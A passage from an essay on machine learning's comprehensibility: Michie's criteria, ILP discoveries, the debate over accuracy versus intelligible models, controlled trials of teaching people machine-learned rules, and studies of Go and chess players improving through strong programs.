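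Michie himself took part in Statlog, a very large comparison of free-standing performance that ran as a European project from 1990 to 1993. Twelve laboratories tested about 20 algorithms on about 20 industrial data sets, and Michie co-edited the book of results. Rule induction had the best average performance, so accuracy was not yet a reason to give up rules. Muggleton and Michie later regretted that the project had not tried to measure how comprehensible the results were.

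Muggleton and Michie wrote this in their 1996 paper on the duality principle, which came out of consultancy work for British Telecom (BT). BT was planning a research programme on machine intelligence and saw communication between people and machines as a business opportunity. They wanted the company to learn from two earlier projects. Japan's Fifth Generation project had sensibly chosen logic as its common language but left out machine learning. CYC, an American project to build a huge knowledge store, had found no large-scale industrial use after ten years. Muggleton and Michie blamed both disappointments largely on entering knowledge by hand.

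Their solution was the two-layer design described earlier, which used ILP to produce and revise the readable layer. The paper was a proposal, so it contained no evidence that people could understand such software.

### Rules that scientists read

ILP had its best results in chemistry and biology. The program in the drug design project compared pairs of compounds built on the same molecular frame. One of its rules, paraphrased, is that drug A is better than drug B if A has a group at position 4, B has no group at position 5, and A's group at position 3 is small and polar, does not donate hydrogen bonds, and does not accept a certain kind of electron. The rule is hard to remember, but a chemist can check every condition against drawings of the molecules. The scientists also reported that the rules helped them better understand how the drugs fit the enzyme.

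Other programs learned to predict how proteins fold and to identify compounds that cause mutations. Ross King, Muggleton and two colleagues published the mutation study in 1996. Their program received little more than the atoms of each molecule and the bonds between them. Standard statistical analysis had worked poorly on some of the compounds. Among these, the program found that a double bond linked to a ring of five atoms was a warning sign of mutation risk, which chemists could look for themselves.

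Muggleton and Michie argued that inductive logic programming was the only kind of machine learning to have produced new knowledge that experts could understand and leading journals would publish for its own sake. They proposed judging explicit knowledge by whether refereed journals accepted it, and black boxes by their accuracy.

Refereeing is a useful test, and in one way it is harder to pass than the ultra-strong criterion, because a referee is supposed to reject a discovery that isn't new. But a referee can approve a rule without ever using it. None of these accounts gives a figure for how well chemists could predict a compound's effects before and after reading the rules, so it is unknown how much their skill improved.

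### Counting symbols

A program that searches for a readable rule may consider thousands of candidates, too many for a person to judge each one. It needs a measure of readability that it can calculate, and size is the obvious choice. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) observed that most algorithms for learning comprehensible models used size to guide the search.

Michie helped promote this practice. In 1994 he, Muggleton and two colleagues issued a public challenge based on Michalski's trains. Programs had to find a rule that separated ten eastbound trains from ten westbound ones, and the shortest rule won. The organisers measured a rule's size by counting every symbol except commas, brackets and full stops. One example rule, with a size of 23, classified a train as eastbound if it had a car with a peaked roof, or a sequence of cars with loads of the same shape that ended in a short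 car. The winning rule had a size of 16, three symbols fewer than the rule the organisers had used to label the trains.

The count depends on the vocabulary the organisers supplied. The specimen rule uses six symbols to state that two cars carry loads of the same shape. If the vocabulary had included a relation called "same load", three symbols would have been enough, and the size would have fallen from 23 to 20 without any change in meaning. Replacing "short" with an arbitrary name like CIGOL's `p39` would make the rule much harder to read but leave its size the same.

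Size also doesn't account for how a model is presented. *Understanding what machine learning produces*, a survey from the University of Waikato, emphasises that the graphic form of a structure strongly affects comprehension. Comparing the sizes of different kinds of model is harder still. *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that a very simple support vector machine, usually considered a black box, may be easier to interpret than a very complex decision tree.

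People don't always prefer short rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected about 3,000 online judgements of which of two rules was more plausible. They found no strong preference for the shorter rule, and in some subject areas a weak preference for the longer one. A longer rule may give more reasons to believe it. But a plausible rule isn't necessarily useful, because someone may find a long rule convincing and still be unable to apply it from memory.

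Size is still a reasonable warning at the extremes, as with the 83-node chess tree, but researchers go wrong when they treat a smaller number as proof that people understand more. The habit has lasted. A catalogue by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists file size in bytes among the measures of an explanation's complexity.

A few researchers did test people. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Johan Huysmans and others in which people solved problems using models in different formats. They were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables. In 2016 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people described a class about three times as accurately from a set of independent rules as from a list in which each rule applied only if the earlier ones did not. Neither experiment compared these people with others who had studied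 only the data.

### Breiman's case for accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman argued for putting accuracy first in a 2001 article, "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". He also cared about understanding, but thought that statisticians were wrong to seek it in simple models that predict badly. Such a model is probably a poor picture of nature, so people who study it learn about the model rather than about nature.

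Breiman wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements for each. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was wrong about who survived in roughly 17 per cent of cases. Breiman's random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees grown from random samples of the data, was wrong in about 12 per cent. Nobody can read the whole forest as a single rule, but Breiman could scramble one measurement at a time and see how much worse the predictions became. Two measurements stood out that the regression had not identified as important.

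This seriously challenges Michie's argument, because it means people can learn from a program they can't read if they can experiment on it, much as Roycroft learned from the chess database. They might even learn something false from a readable model.

Breiman also pointed out that many different models may fit the same data almost equally well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five measurements out of thirty, and several may predict about as well as the best one while suggesting different causes. An expert who studies one simple rule may learn to predict better, which would count as success under the ultra-strong criterion, and still be wrong about why the rule works.

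Neural networks then greatly strengthened the practical case for accuracy. In 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. The network had some 60 million weights. A person reading one weight a second, eight hours a day, would need nearly six years to read them all.

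Deep learning systems also learned which features of a picture mattered, avoiding much of the work that Quinlan and Shapiro had relied on people to do. Requiring these systems to use a vocabulary that people already had would have meant giving up one of deep learning's main advantages.

### The defence of intelligible models

In his 1994 lecture *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, Kodratoff based the case for comprehensibility on the industrial uses of machine learning. Piltaver and colleagues likewise call comprehensibility the decisive factor in whether people use a classifier in practice. That claim was plausible for systems like the one at Karlstad, where specialists wanted to check the rules, but it was not true of industry as a whole by 2016, when companies were using neural networks for speech recognition and translation.

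Alex Freitas, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, argued in a 2014 position paper that a model has to make sense to the people who know the subject. Experts may distrust a model because it is too simple, or reject it because it contradicts something they are sure of, as a lending rule would if a higher income made a loan less likely. Freitas suggested building experts' expectations into the learning process. This makes models easier to accept, but it can also exclude results that are surprising but true, which would add most to human knowledge.

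Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denied that people generally have to choose between accuracy and intelligibility. Her argument, which she set out most fully in 2018 and 2019, applies to data with meaningful attributes, such as a person's age or medical history. She used Breiman's point about multiple models in favour of simple ones, arguing that if many models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It consists of three short rules that use only age, sex and the number of previous offences, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts.

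Rudin also objected to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the two disagree in one case out of ten, the explanation is wrong for those cases, and the user doesn't know which they are. This is a good reason to use an intelligible model for decisions about bail. It is less helpful for photographs, where the raw data are millions of pixels and nobody has found a few short rules for recognising a dog.

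Rudin mainly wanted people to be able to check and challenge a decision. A judge can do this with the three rules on a sheet of paper, but she may learn nothing new about defendants from them. Michie wanted people to learn something new, so even if everyone had used intelligible models, that would have met only part of his demand.

### Who kept the criteria in use

Michie's three criteria had little influence on research in these years, and he did little to promote them himself. His 1995 paper doesn't cite the 1988 one, and neither does the BT paper. Sammut's 2013 essay discusses Michie at length but doesn't mention the criteria. In it, Sammut warned that machine learning might become "just another branch of statistics" and said that big data had distracted researchers from machines that build up concepts over time. He traced the statistical methods partly to ID3, which Quinlan wrote after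 Michie challenged a class at Stanford to predict wins in a chess ending.

Other researchers worked on similar problems without citing them. Webb's *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts* (1996) described a program that let an expert and a learning algorithm edit the same set of rules. The algorithm would not change a rule that the expert had marked as good. Sixteen students used the program to build a system for an invented medical problem, and rated the program 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use. The questionnaire did not test whether they had become better at diagnosis.

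ILP researchers kept using the strong criterion because their programs produced explicit rules anyway. Muggleton, at Imperial College London, and Ute Schmid, at the University of Bamberg, then took up the ultra-strong criterion with their colleagues. Writers on explainable AI began to cite it too, often in the group's wording, as in *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020). *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, classes most modern machine learning as weak by Michie's standard, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

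*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) requires the user to understand what the machine has learned, but it measures the result by "joint performance". That can improve even if the user would do no better working alone.

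## 2017 to 2025: controlled trials of teaching people what a machine has learned

To find out whether a person has learned something from a machine, an experimenter has to test the person without it. Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and their colleagues borrowed a method from schools, the reading comprehension test, in which a child reads a short passage and answers questions about it. The child has to infer some answers that the passage doesn't state. The share of correct answers measures how well the child understood the passage.

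The group replaced the passage with a logic program along these lines:

```
r(A,B) :- q(A,C), q(C,B).
q(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
q(A,B) :- father(A,B).
father(tom,anna).
mother(anna,ben).
```

The reader has to say whether `r(tom,ben)` is true. It is, because Tom is Anna's father and Anna is Ben's mother. The reader has to work out that `r` stands for "grandparent" and `q` for "parent".

Muggleton and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility for a given group of people as their average accuracy in classifying new, randomly chosen cases after they have studied the program briefly and can no longer see it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call this one of the few attempts at an operational definition, and describe the kind of interpretability it captures as "syntactic". Roughly, it measures whether people can follow a rule as written, not whether they find it believable. A person could therefore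 comprehend a false rule perfectly, but this matters less in a test of the ultra-strong criterion, because the experimenter marks the answers against the truth and a false rule would lead to low marks.

### The explanatory effect

The ultra-strong test needs two groups. One group studies only examples, and its average score is the unaided comprehension, C(unaided). The other group studies an explanation based on what the machine learned from the same examples, and its average is the machine-explained comprehension, C(explained). By definition, nobody can look at the examples or the explanation during the test, so both scores measure unaided performance. Ai and colleagues call the difference the explanatory effect:

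E = C(explained) − C(unaided)

If people with the explanation get 78 per cent right and people with only the examples get 65 per cent, the explanatory effect is +13 percentage points. The effect can be negative even when everybody improves. In the earlier example of the ultra-strong criterion, people who read the rules improved to 80 per cent but people who studied the data reached 85, so the effect is −5 points and the explanation is harmful by this definition.

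A small difference may be due to chance, so in their later work on sorting, Ai and colleagues call an explanation beneficial or harmful only if the difference is statistically significant. Suppose each group has 29 people and the scores have a standard deviation of 24 points, so about two thirds of people score within 24 points of the average. A difference of 13 points would then be only just significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and we could conclude very little from a difference of 5 points.

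According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), Michie's criteria seem to cover only one-way communication, from the machine to the person. The explanatory effect has the same limitation, because participants in these trials can't ask about an explanation that puzzles them. It therefore measures the effect of one fixed text or picture, and a machine that answered questions might teach the same rule better.

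### Family trees and invented chemistry

The 2018 paper contains two experiments. The experiment on names and concepts tested 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. They read programs for four family relations and answered seven questions about each. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the programs, while others saw meaningless labels.

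Students who named a relation correctly also scored higher on questions about it. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for students who named it wrongly. But telling students to think of a name before answering didn't help, so a correct name may be a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it.

The experiment also gives some reason to distrust symbol counts. "Great-grandparent" takes eight rules without the concept of a parent and three with it. Muggleton and colleagues expected the shorter version to be easier, but found only weak evidence of this (p = 0.09), among students who were given meaningless labels and not prompted to think of a name first. The program for "ancestor" is also short, but it produced the lowest scores. It is recursive, meaning it refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor.

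To test the ultra-strong criterion, the researchers disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry. Metagol, an ILP program, learned the rules from a few positive and negative examples. The participants were 43 students who knew Prolog. Of these, 22 saw only the examples at first. They tried to write down the rule, took a test, read Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task, then read Metagol's rules and took only the second test. The session took about twenty minutes.

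Only one of the 22 students found the correct rule from the examples, and the researchers left this student out of the comparison of scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they read Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards (p < 0.001). The students who went straight to the rules averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower than 5.24.

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 includes any benefit of taking the test twice. Comparing the two groups avoids this and gives an explanatory effect of 2.57 questions, or about 37 percentage points. Judging by the published standard deviations, that is 3.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Putting the successful student back would raise the self-study average only to 2.0.

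Muggleton and colleagues called the result a "world first" demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The effect is large, but two features of the test probably made it larger. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get 2.5 of them right on average, and students could also answer "don't know" or leave a question blank. The self-study group did worse than guessing, presumably because many students chose not to answer. Some of the gain may therefore have come from students becoming willing to answer.

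The students may also have had the rules in front of them when they answered. In the experiment on names, the program appeared again on the page with the first question, although the definition includes the words "without further sight". The chemistry experiment seems to have presented its rules similarly. If so, the students showed that they could follow an unfamiliar rule, which is easier than remembering it.

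### The cognitive window

An explanation can fail because people can't learn the rule, or because the rule doesn't make the task easier once they have learned it. Ai and colleagues tried to predict both kinds of failure. Their cognitive window turns Michie's human window into two limits that researchers can calculate.

The limit on length treats a learner as somebody who searches through all the sets of rules they could form. Suppose a set has n clauses (a clause is a single "if" statement) with at most j conditions each. If there are p concepts to choose from and m templates for a clause, the number of possible sets is

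m<sup>n</sup> × p<sup>(1+j)n</sup>

Ai and colleagues used four templates, two concepts and two conditions for the game in the next trial, so each clause multiplies the number of possible sets of clauses by 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 sets, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. They conjecture that an explanation does harm when there are more sets than a particular group of people can search.

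People probably don't search through billions of alternatives when they read a rule already written out for them. But with a fixed vocabulary, the number of alternatives grows with every clause, so it ranks explanations in the same order as a count of clauses would. People plausibly find more clauses harder to remember.

The limit on mental work depends on how many symbols a person has to keep in mind while applying a rule. In noughts and crosses, for example, the rule `move(A,B)` means that a player can get from position A to position B in one move. A position counts as 10 symbols, one for each of the nine squares and one for the board. The name of a relation counts as one symbol, and so does an unknown.

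| What the person keeps in mind | Cost |
|---|---|
| The question: what can I reach from this position? | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| The answer: this position leads to that one | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| "True" | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

According to the conjecture, an explanation has no benefit unless applying it takes less work than solving the problem with the fewest possible concepts. One concept that can save work is the pair, which is two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty. If X can move so that X has two pairs and O has none, X will win next turn, because O can block only one pair. Checking this takes two statements, "X has two pairs" and "O has no pairs", at 13 units of work each. A player without the concept has to go through O's four possible replies, at 21 units each, and then find X's answer to every one.

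Part of this saving comes from how Ai and colleagues count. They treat "X has two pairs" as a single statement and ignore the work of finding out whether it is true. A person has to look along eight lines to count the pairs. A practised player may see them at a glance, as chess players see a check, but a novice who has just learned the concept probably won't.

### A game in which explanations did harm

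Before their main trial, Ai and colleagues ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. They found no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game too well to improve much, and the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils.

So the researchers disguised this game too, as the Island Game. Two players take turns to claim nine territories spread across three islands. Each territory is marked with one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations exactly match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people will notice.

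Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then faced rotated or flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone saw the right answers, and one group also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that an ILP program called MIPlain had learned. The main analysis, published in 2021, covered 58 of 90 people recruited online, 29 in each group. The researchers picked those whose scores on the first 15 positions were close to average, to exclude people who already played well or who might be struggling with the software.

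The effect of the explanations depended on how many moves away the win was. For wins in one move, explanations made no difference. For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better than the self-study group (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, the scores of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005), and Ai and colleagues concluded that the explanations had left these people worse off than self-study would have.

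This pattern fits the cognitive window. The rule for winning in one move saves no work, while the rule about pairs saves a lot. The full strategy for winning in three takes seven clauses, and the researchers think people learned only parts of it. The first step is to make a single pair, which forces O to block. Someone who remembers only that step will make pairs in the wrong places and may abandon a better method of their own.

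However, the researchers estimated the limit on length from the same experiment. They asked some participants to describe their strategies, and found that online participants rarely covered more than two clauses and students rarely more than four. They took these numbers as the limits and noted that seven exceeds both. Measuring the limit in one group of people and using it to predict the length at which explanations start to harm another group would be more convincing.

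The evidence of harm is also stronger than the evidence of benefit. Testing three kinds of position gives three chances to get a lucky result, and a common correction for this lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. Only the harm is significant at that level. A second sample, of students at the University of Bamberg, was too small to help, since the analysis compared seven people who had explanations with two who didn't.

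Thirty of the online participants described the strategies behind some of their moves. Even for wins in two, only 2 of 37 answers from people who had seen explanations described the strategy well, compared with 1 of 33 from the self-study group. These shares are probably too low, because the researchers asked mainly about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over. The Bamberg students did better, with 9 good answers out of 23 after explanations. People who play better without being able to say why have gained something, but, like the typist's knowledge of the keyboard, it is an insecure addition to human knowledge.

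### Teaching people to sort

If a long explanation fails because people can't take it in all at once, teaching it in steps might help. In a trial reported in a 2022 preprint, Ai and colleagues tested this idea with merge sort, a method computers use to put a list in order. Its basic step is to merge two lists that are already in order into one. To merge 4, 6 with 2, 5, one compares the first item in each list, takes the smaller (2), and repeats until both lists are empty. Merge sort starts with single items and merges them into longer and longer lists.

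An ILP program needs five clauses to define sorting, chosen from a vocabulary of six concepts. If it has already learned to merge, it needs only three clauses, from a vocabulary of eight. Learning to merge first therefore reduces the number of possible definitions from 6<sup>5</sup> = 7,776 to 8<sup>3</sup> = 512, by a simplified version of the count used for the cognitive window. Ai and colleagues predicted that learning to merge first would help people in the same way.

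Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, which they could judge only by comparing two at a time on a balance. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed 79 whose scores on a short reasoning test were close to average. Two of the four groups, each of about 20 people, learned merging before sorting, and the other two learned sorting before merging. One group of each kind received explanations of merging, but nobody received an explanation of sorting. Everyone took the same sorting test at the end, with a score of 1 for a perfectly ordered row and lower scores the further the fruits were from their correct places.

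People who had learned merging first did significantly better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on the average score for either merging or sorting.

The benefit of the order may have a duller cause than the researchers proposed. The groups that learned merging first had practised sorting immediately before the final test, while the others had spent the time in between on merging. Ai and colleagues acknowledged that people may simply remember recent material better. They replied that people had also changed how they sorted, which better recall would not explain. To show this, they matched each person's sequence of comparisons to computer sorting methods, and reported the method whose use had grown most in each group:

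| Group | Method | People who used it in training | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quick sort | 7 | 13 |
| Merging first, no explanations | Merge sort | 2 | 9 |
| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort | 4 | 10 |
| Sorting first, no explanations | Insertion sort | 7 | 18 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the one to dictionary sort. Quick sort divides a list into items lighter and heavier than a chosen one and then sorts each part. Ai and colleagues argue that explanations of merging helped people discover efficient methods such as this. They also report that people in the first group scored an average of 0.834 when they used quick sort and 0.729 when they used other methods.

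This is weak evidence that the explanations helped. The people who came closest to reinventing merge sort had practised merging without an explanation. They averaged 0.872 when they used merge sort and 0.827 when they didn't, so even their other methods did about as well as quick sort in the group with explanations. The researchers also had 24 variants of sorting methods to match and selected the most striking changes, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

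Ai and colleagues had predicted that explanations wouldn't improve merging, because applying the explained rule takes as much effort as merging without it. The result agrees with the prediction, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. With about 40 people in each group, it had roughly a 60 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation.

### Explanations written by language models

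In the Island Game and sorting trials, templates turned a program's rules into readable explanations, and experts had to design new templates for each subject. In 2025 Lun Ai, again the lead author, worked with Muggleton and colleagues to test whether large language models could take over this work.

The task was to find the one broken gate in an electrical circuit, and participants chose which point to test first. With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four suspects, while a test that separates one from the other seven usually leaves seven. The researchers scored each choice by its expected information, which is 1 bit for the even split and about 0.54 bits for the split of one and seven. They then rescaled the scores so that the best available test always earned 1.

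An ILP program learned this strategy from circuits. Two language models specialised for code put its rules into plain English, and a reasoning model combined their versions into one explanation. Three models, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, graded the explanations. The researchers then checked the top quarter for mistakes and made the final choice themselves. For one task they had to reject highly graded explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit.

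The researchers analysed 144 of the trial's 150 participants. Forty studied alone, 62 received the language models' explanations and 42 received short explanations by experts. All practised on circuits. The test then covered circuits and two other problems with the same underlying strategy, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The main analysis, which the researchers had registered in advance, showed no significant difference between the groups for circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

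The expert explanations failed this test too, so the language models can't be the only reason for the failure. Perhaps the strategy was too easy to pick up by practice, or too hard to learn from any short text.

The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this subgroup, people with expert explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than people who had studied alone (p = 0.046), while the language models' explanations still gave no advantage. Muggleton and colleagues rightly present this as exploratory, because it rests on about 19 people per group and one of several ways to divide the participants. They suggest that the experts' texts worked better because they were brief and kept to the main rule, whereas the models' texts were well organised but wordy.

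The grades were also misleading. The language models rated their own group's explanations above the hand-made ones from the Island Game and the sorting trial, partly because the hand-made ones lacked context and depth. But the hand-made explanations had helped people find wins in two moves, while the new ones did not measurably help anyone. Models released after early 2025 may well explain better, but a high rating from another model would be poor evidence of that.

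### Other groups' trials

All four trials come from one circle of researchers, but others have also taught people what machines had worked out. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes a program that converts a machine's planning strategy into a flowchart. People made better decisions with the flowcharts, and learned more from them than from feedback on their performance. This comparison is close to the one in the ultra-strong criterion, because people who practise with feedback are also learning from examples.

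In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), participants planned an aeroplane's route through a network of airports. Each flight made a profit or a loss, and planning also had a cost. The machine discovered better strategies than people's own, and watching a few step-by-step demonstrations of them significantly improved people's decisions in two experiments. Because this tutor taught by demonstration, it would not meet Michie's definition, which requires explicit symbols.

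In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) also found that an automated tutor worked better than conventional training. The benefit lasted and carried over to a harder task.

These results are more encouraging than those of the sorting and circuit trials, perhaps because of the choice of problem. The researchers who made the flowcharts expect their method to work best where people's intuitions are poor and the best strategy is fairly simple. Both conditions also held for the invented chemistry, where hardly anyone found the rule but most could apply it.

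### How much of Michie's criterion the trials satisfy

Michie's criterion describes what a particular system achieves, so one convincing success is enough to show that a machine can meet it. The chemistry trial comes close, because Metagol produced explicit rules and students who read them did much better than students who saw the examples. The main doubt is whether the students had learned the rules or were reading them off the screen. Later failures show that people don't automatically learn from a rule that is accurate and explicit, but they don't invalidate this result.

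In the other three trials, people helped to write or select the explanations. The Island Game therefore shows that a machine's discovery can help people once someone has explained it in suitable words. Michie wanted the machine to word the explanation too, but when the group tried to automate most of that work in 2025, it found no benefit.

The four trials also tested people in the same session they learned in. A student who applies a rule correctly after ten minutes may have forgotten it a week later, in which case human knowledge hasn't grown. Callaway and colleagues' result suggests that such learning can last, but nobody in Muggleton and Schmid's group has published a comparable follow-up for rules learned by ILP. A follow-up would be cheap, since most participants took part online and researchers could invite them back.

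The researchers had good reasons to use novices and small problems. The trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed that people who already do well have no room to improve, and a disguised problem prevents participants from relying on what they know. Muggleton and colleagues asked for further studies in 2018 and were already running one, in plain language, with people who had no background in logic or programming. Ai and colleagues described the Island Game results as preliminary and the subject as "rather narrow". But an expert brings many more concepts to a problem than a novice, so limits of two or four clauses may be a poor guide to how much a chess master or a chemist could absorb.

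The experimenters also knew every answer beforehand. People understood grandparents, noughts and crosses, merge sort and halving a list of suspects long before any machine learned them. Known answers make marking easy, but a trial doesn't need a rule that somebody already understands. Experimenters could use an endgame database to mark players' moves in positions that baffle masters, and so test whether a machine has taught experts something new.

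## 2016 to 2026: what players have learned from programs stronger than themselves

Professional Go players have been part of an unplanned experiment of this kind since 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and other programs stronger than any person followed within about a year. "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more," Lee said afterwards.

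### Seventy-one years of Go moves

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used records of professional games from 1950 to 2021 to test whether such study had improved players' play. They used a strong program called KataGo to evaluate the first 60 moves of each game, more than 5.8 million moves in all. For each move, KataGo chose the move it considered best, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player had made. The score for a move is 100 minus the difference between the two chances. If the player has a 52 per cent chance of winning after KataGo's move and a 49 per cent chance after their own, their move scores 97.

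The quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also looked in each game for the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game on record. That move had tended to come later and later as the records grew, but after 2016 it suddenly came sooner.

These first new moves also got better. The table compares their average quality with that of all other moves before AlphaGo, which I have set at zero:

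| | Before AlphaGo | After |
|---|---|---|
| The first new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, trying something new usually put a player at a slight disadvantage, which almost disappeared afterwards. But a game has only one first new move among the sixty, so that move's extra improvement of about half a point raises the game's average by only about 0.01 points. Most of the improvement came in the other moves. New ideas may still have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players then handled well, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

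### Memory or understanding

A professional could improve on this measure by memorising the program's openings without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways.

They first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and found that the quality of the rest had risen too. This does not rule out memorisation, because the remaining moves could include memorised ones that were KataGo's second choice or a different program's first choice.

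Their second test covered moves 21 to 50, the later part of the opening. By move 21, 99 per cent of games are unique, so players can't have memorised the right answer for the whole board, yet the quality of their moves still rose. In a third test, quality also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

The other two tests concerned novelty. New moves came earlier in the game even when the researchers counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice. They then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dating them as if they had been played just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been copying new ideas from programs, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

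These tests make it very unlikely that players were just reciting whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against players memorising parts of them. Go players learn standard corner sequences, and a professional who has memorised a program's new one can play it at move 30 of a game unlike any other. Choosing the sequence that suits the rest of the board still takes judgement, so I think some of the improvement probably came from understanding, but the records can't show how much. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

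An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), reports that seeing a program's reasoning processes does seem to improve people's decisions in Go. For a Go program, "reasoning" means the lines of play it has considered and its estimates of who is winning, with no explanation in words. Professionals therefore had to work out the ideas for themselves, much as Roycroft had to with his endgame database.

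### Chess computers and the Iron Curtain

Strong Go programs became available to professionals everywhere at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of professionals who lacked them. Chess computers spread less evenly. They first went on sale in the West in 1977, but a trade embargo and the lack of any Soviet product kept them out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared some 19,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union between 1970 and 2000.

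The main measure was the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when the player loses, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points, enough to make a player about 3 per cent more likely to beat a former equal. Players in the two regions had developed similarly before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, but the difference disappeared after 1989.

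An 11-point gain is small, but it is an average for everyone in a region, including people who never used a chess computer. In a 1987 survey, only about one in six West German chess players had one, so the effect on those who trained with the machines could have been much larger. The end of the Cold War also changed other things for Soviet players, such as how freely they could travel to tournaments, so the opening of the gap in 1977 is better evidence than its closing.

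The gains went mainly to players weaker than the best computer on sale that year. They were also larger in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were presumably harder to find. Both findings suggest that people learned by playing against the machines.

Gaessler and Piezunka did less than Shin and colleagues to separate understanding from memory. They had the chess program Stockfish assess 21 million moves and measured how far each fell short of the best one, in hundredths of a pawn. Western players' moves improved by an average of 0.36 hundredths, which could easily be chance. Their moves as White improved by 0.71, which was statistically significant, but the difference between White and Black was not. Gaessler and Piezunka had expected White play to benefit more, because early computers always opened the same way and people usually took White against them. But a player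 who had only memorised good openings for White would show the same pattern. Repeating the analysis without the opening moves would have been a better test.

Players with access to chess computers learned openings from them, but were slightly worse at exploiting their opponents' blunders. In 93,306 games between the two regions, a serious blunder by the opponent raised a player's chance of winning by 32 percentage points without access to chess computers and by about 30 points with it. Computers don't get tired or distracted, so people who practised against them had fewer chances to learn how to punish the mistakes that result. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI can improve human performance* therefore advises people to practise against human partners as well as machines.

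Chess computers explained nothing, and people still learned from them. Whether they learned the machines' best ideas this way is another matter.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, also by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Top players studied its games when they appeared. In 2019 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, said AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style" (quoted in Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*).

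People who study a program's games tend to notice ideas that resemble their own. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero itself for concepts that people lack, without deciding beforehand what to look for. They then tried to teach the concepts to four of the best players in the world.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations. The network processes a position in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations.

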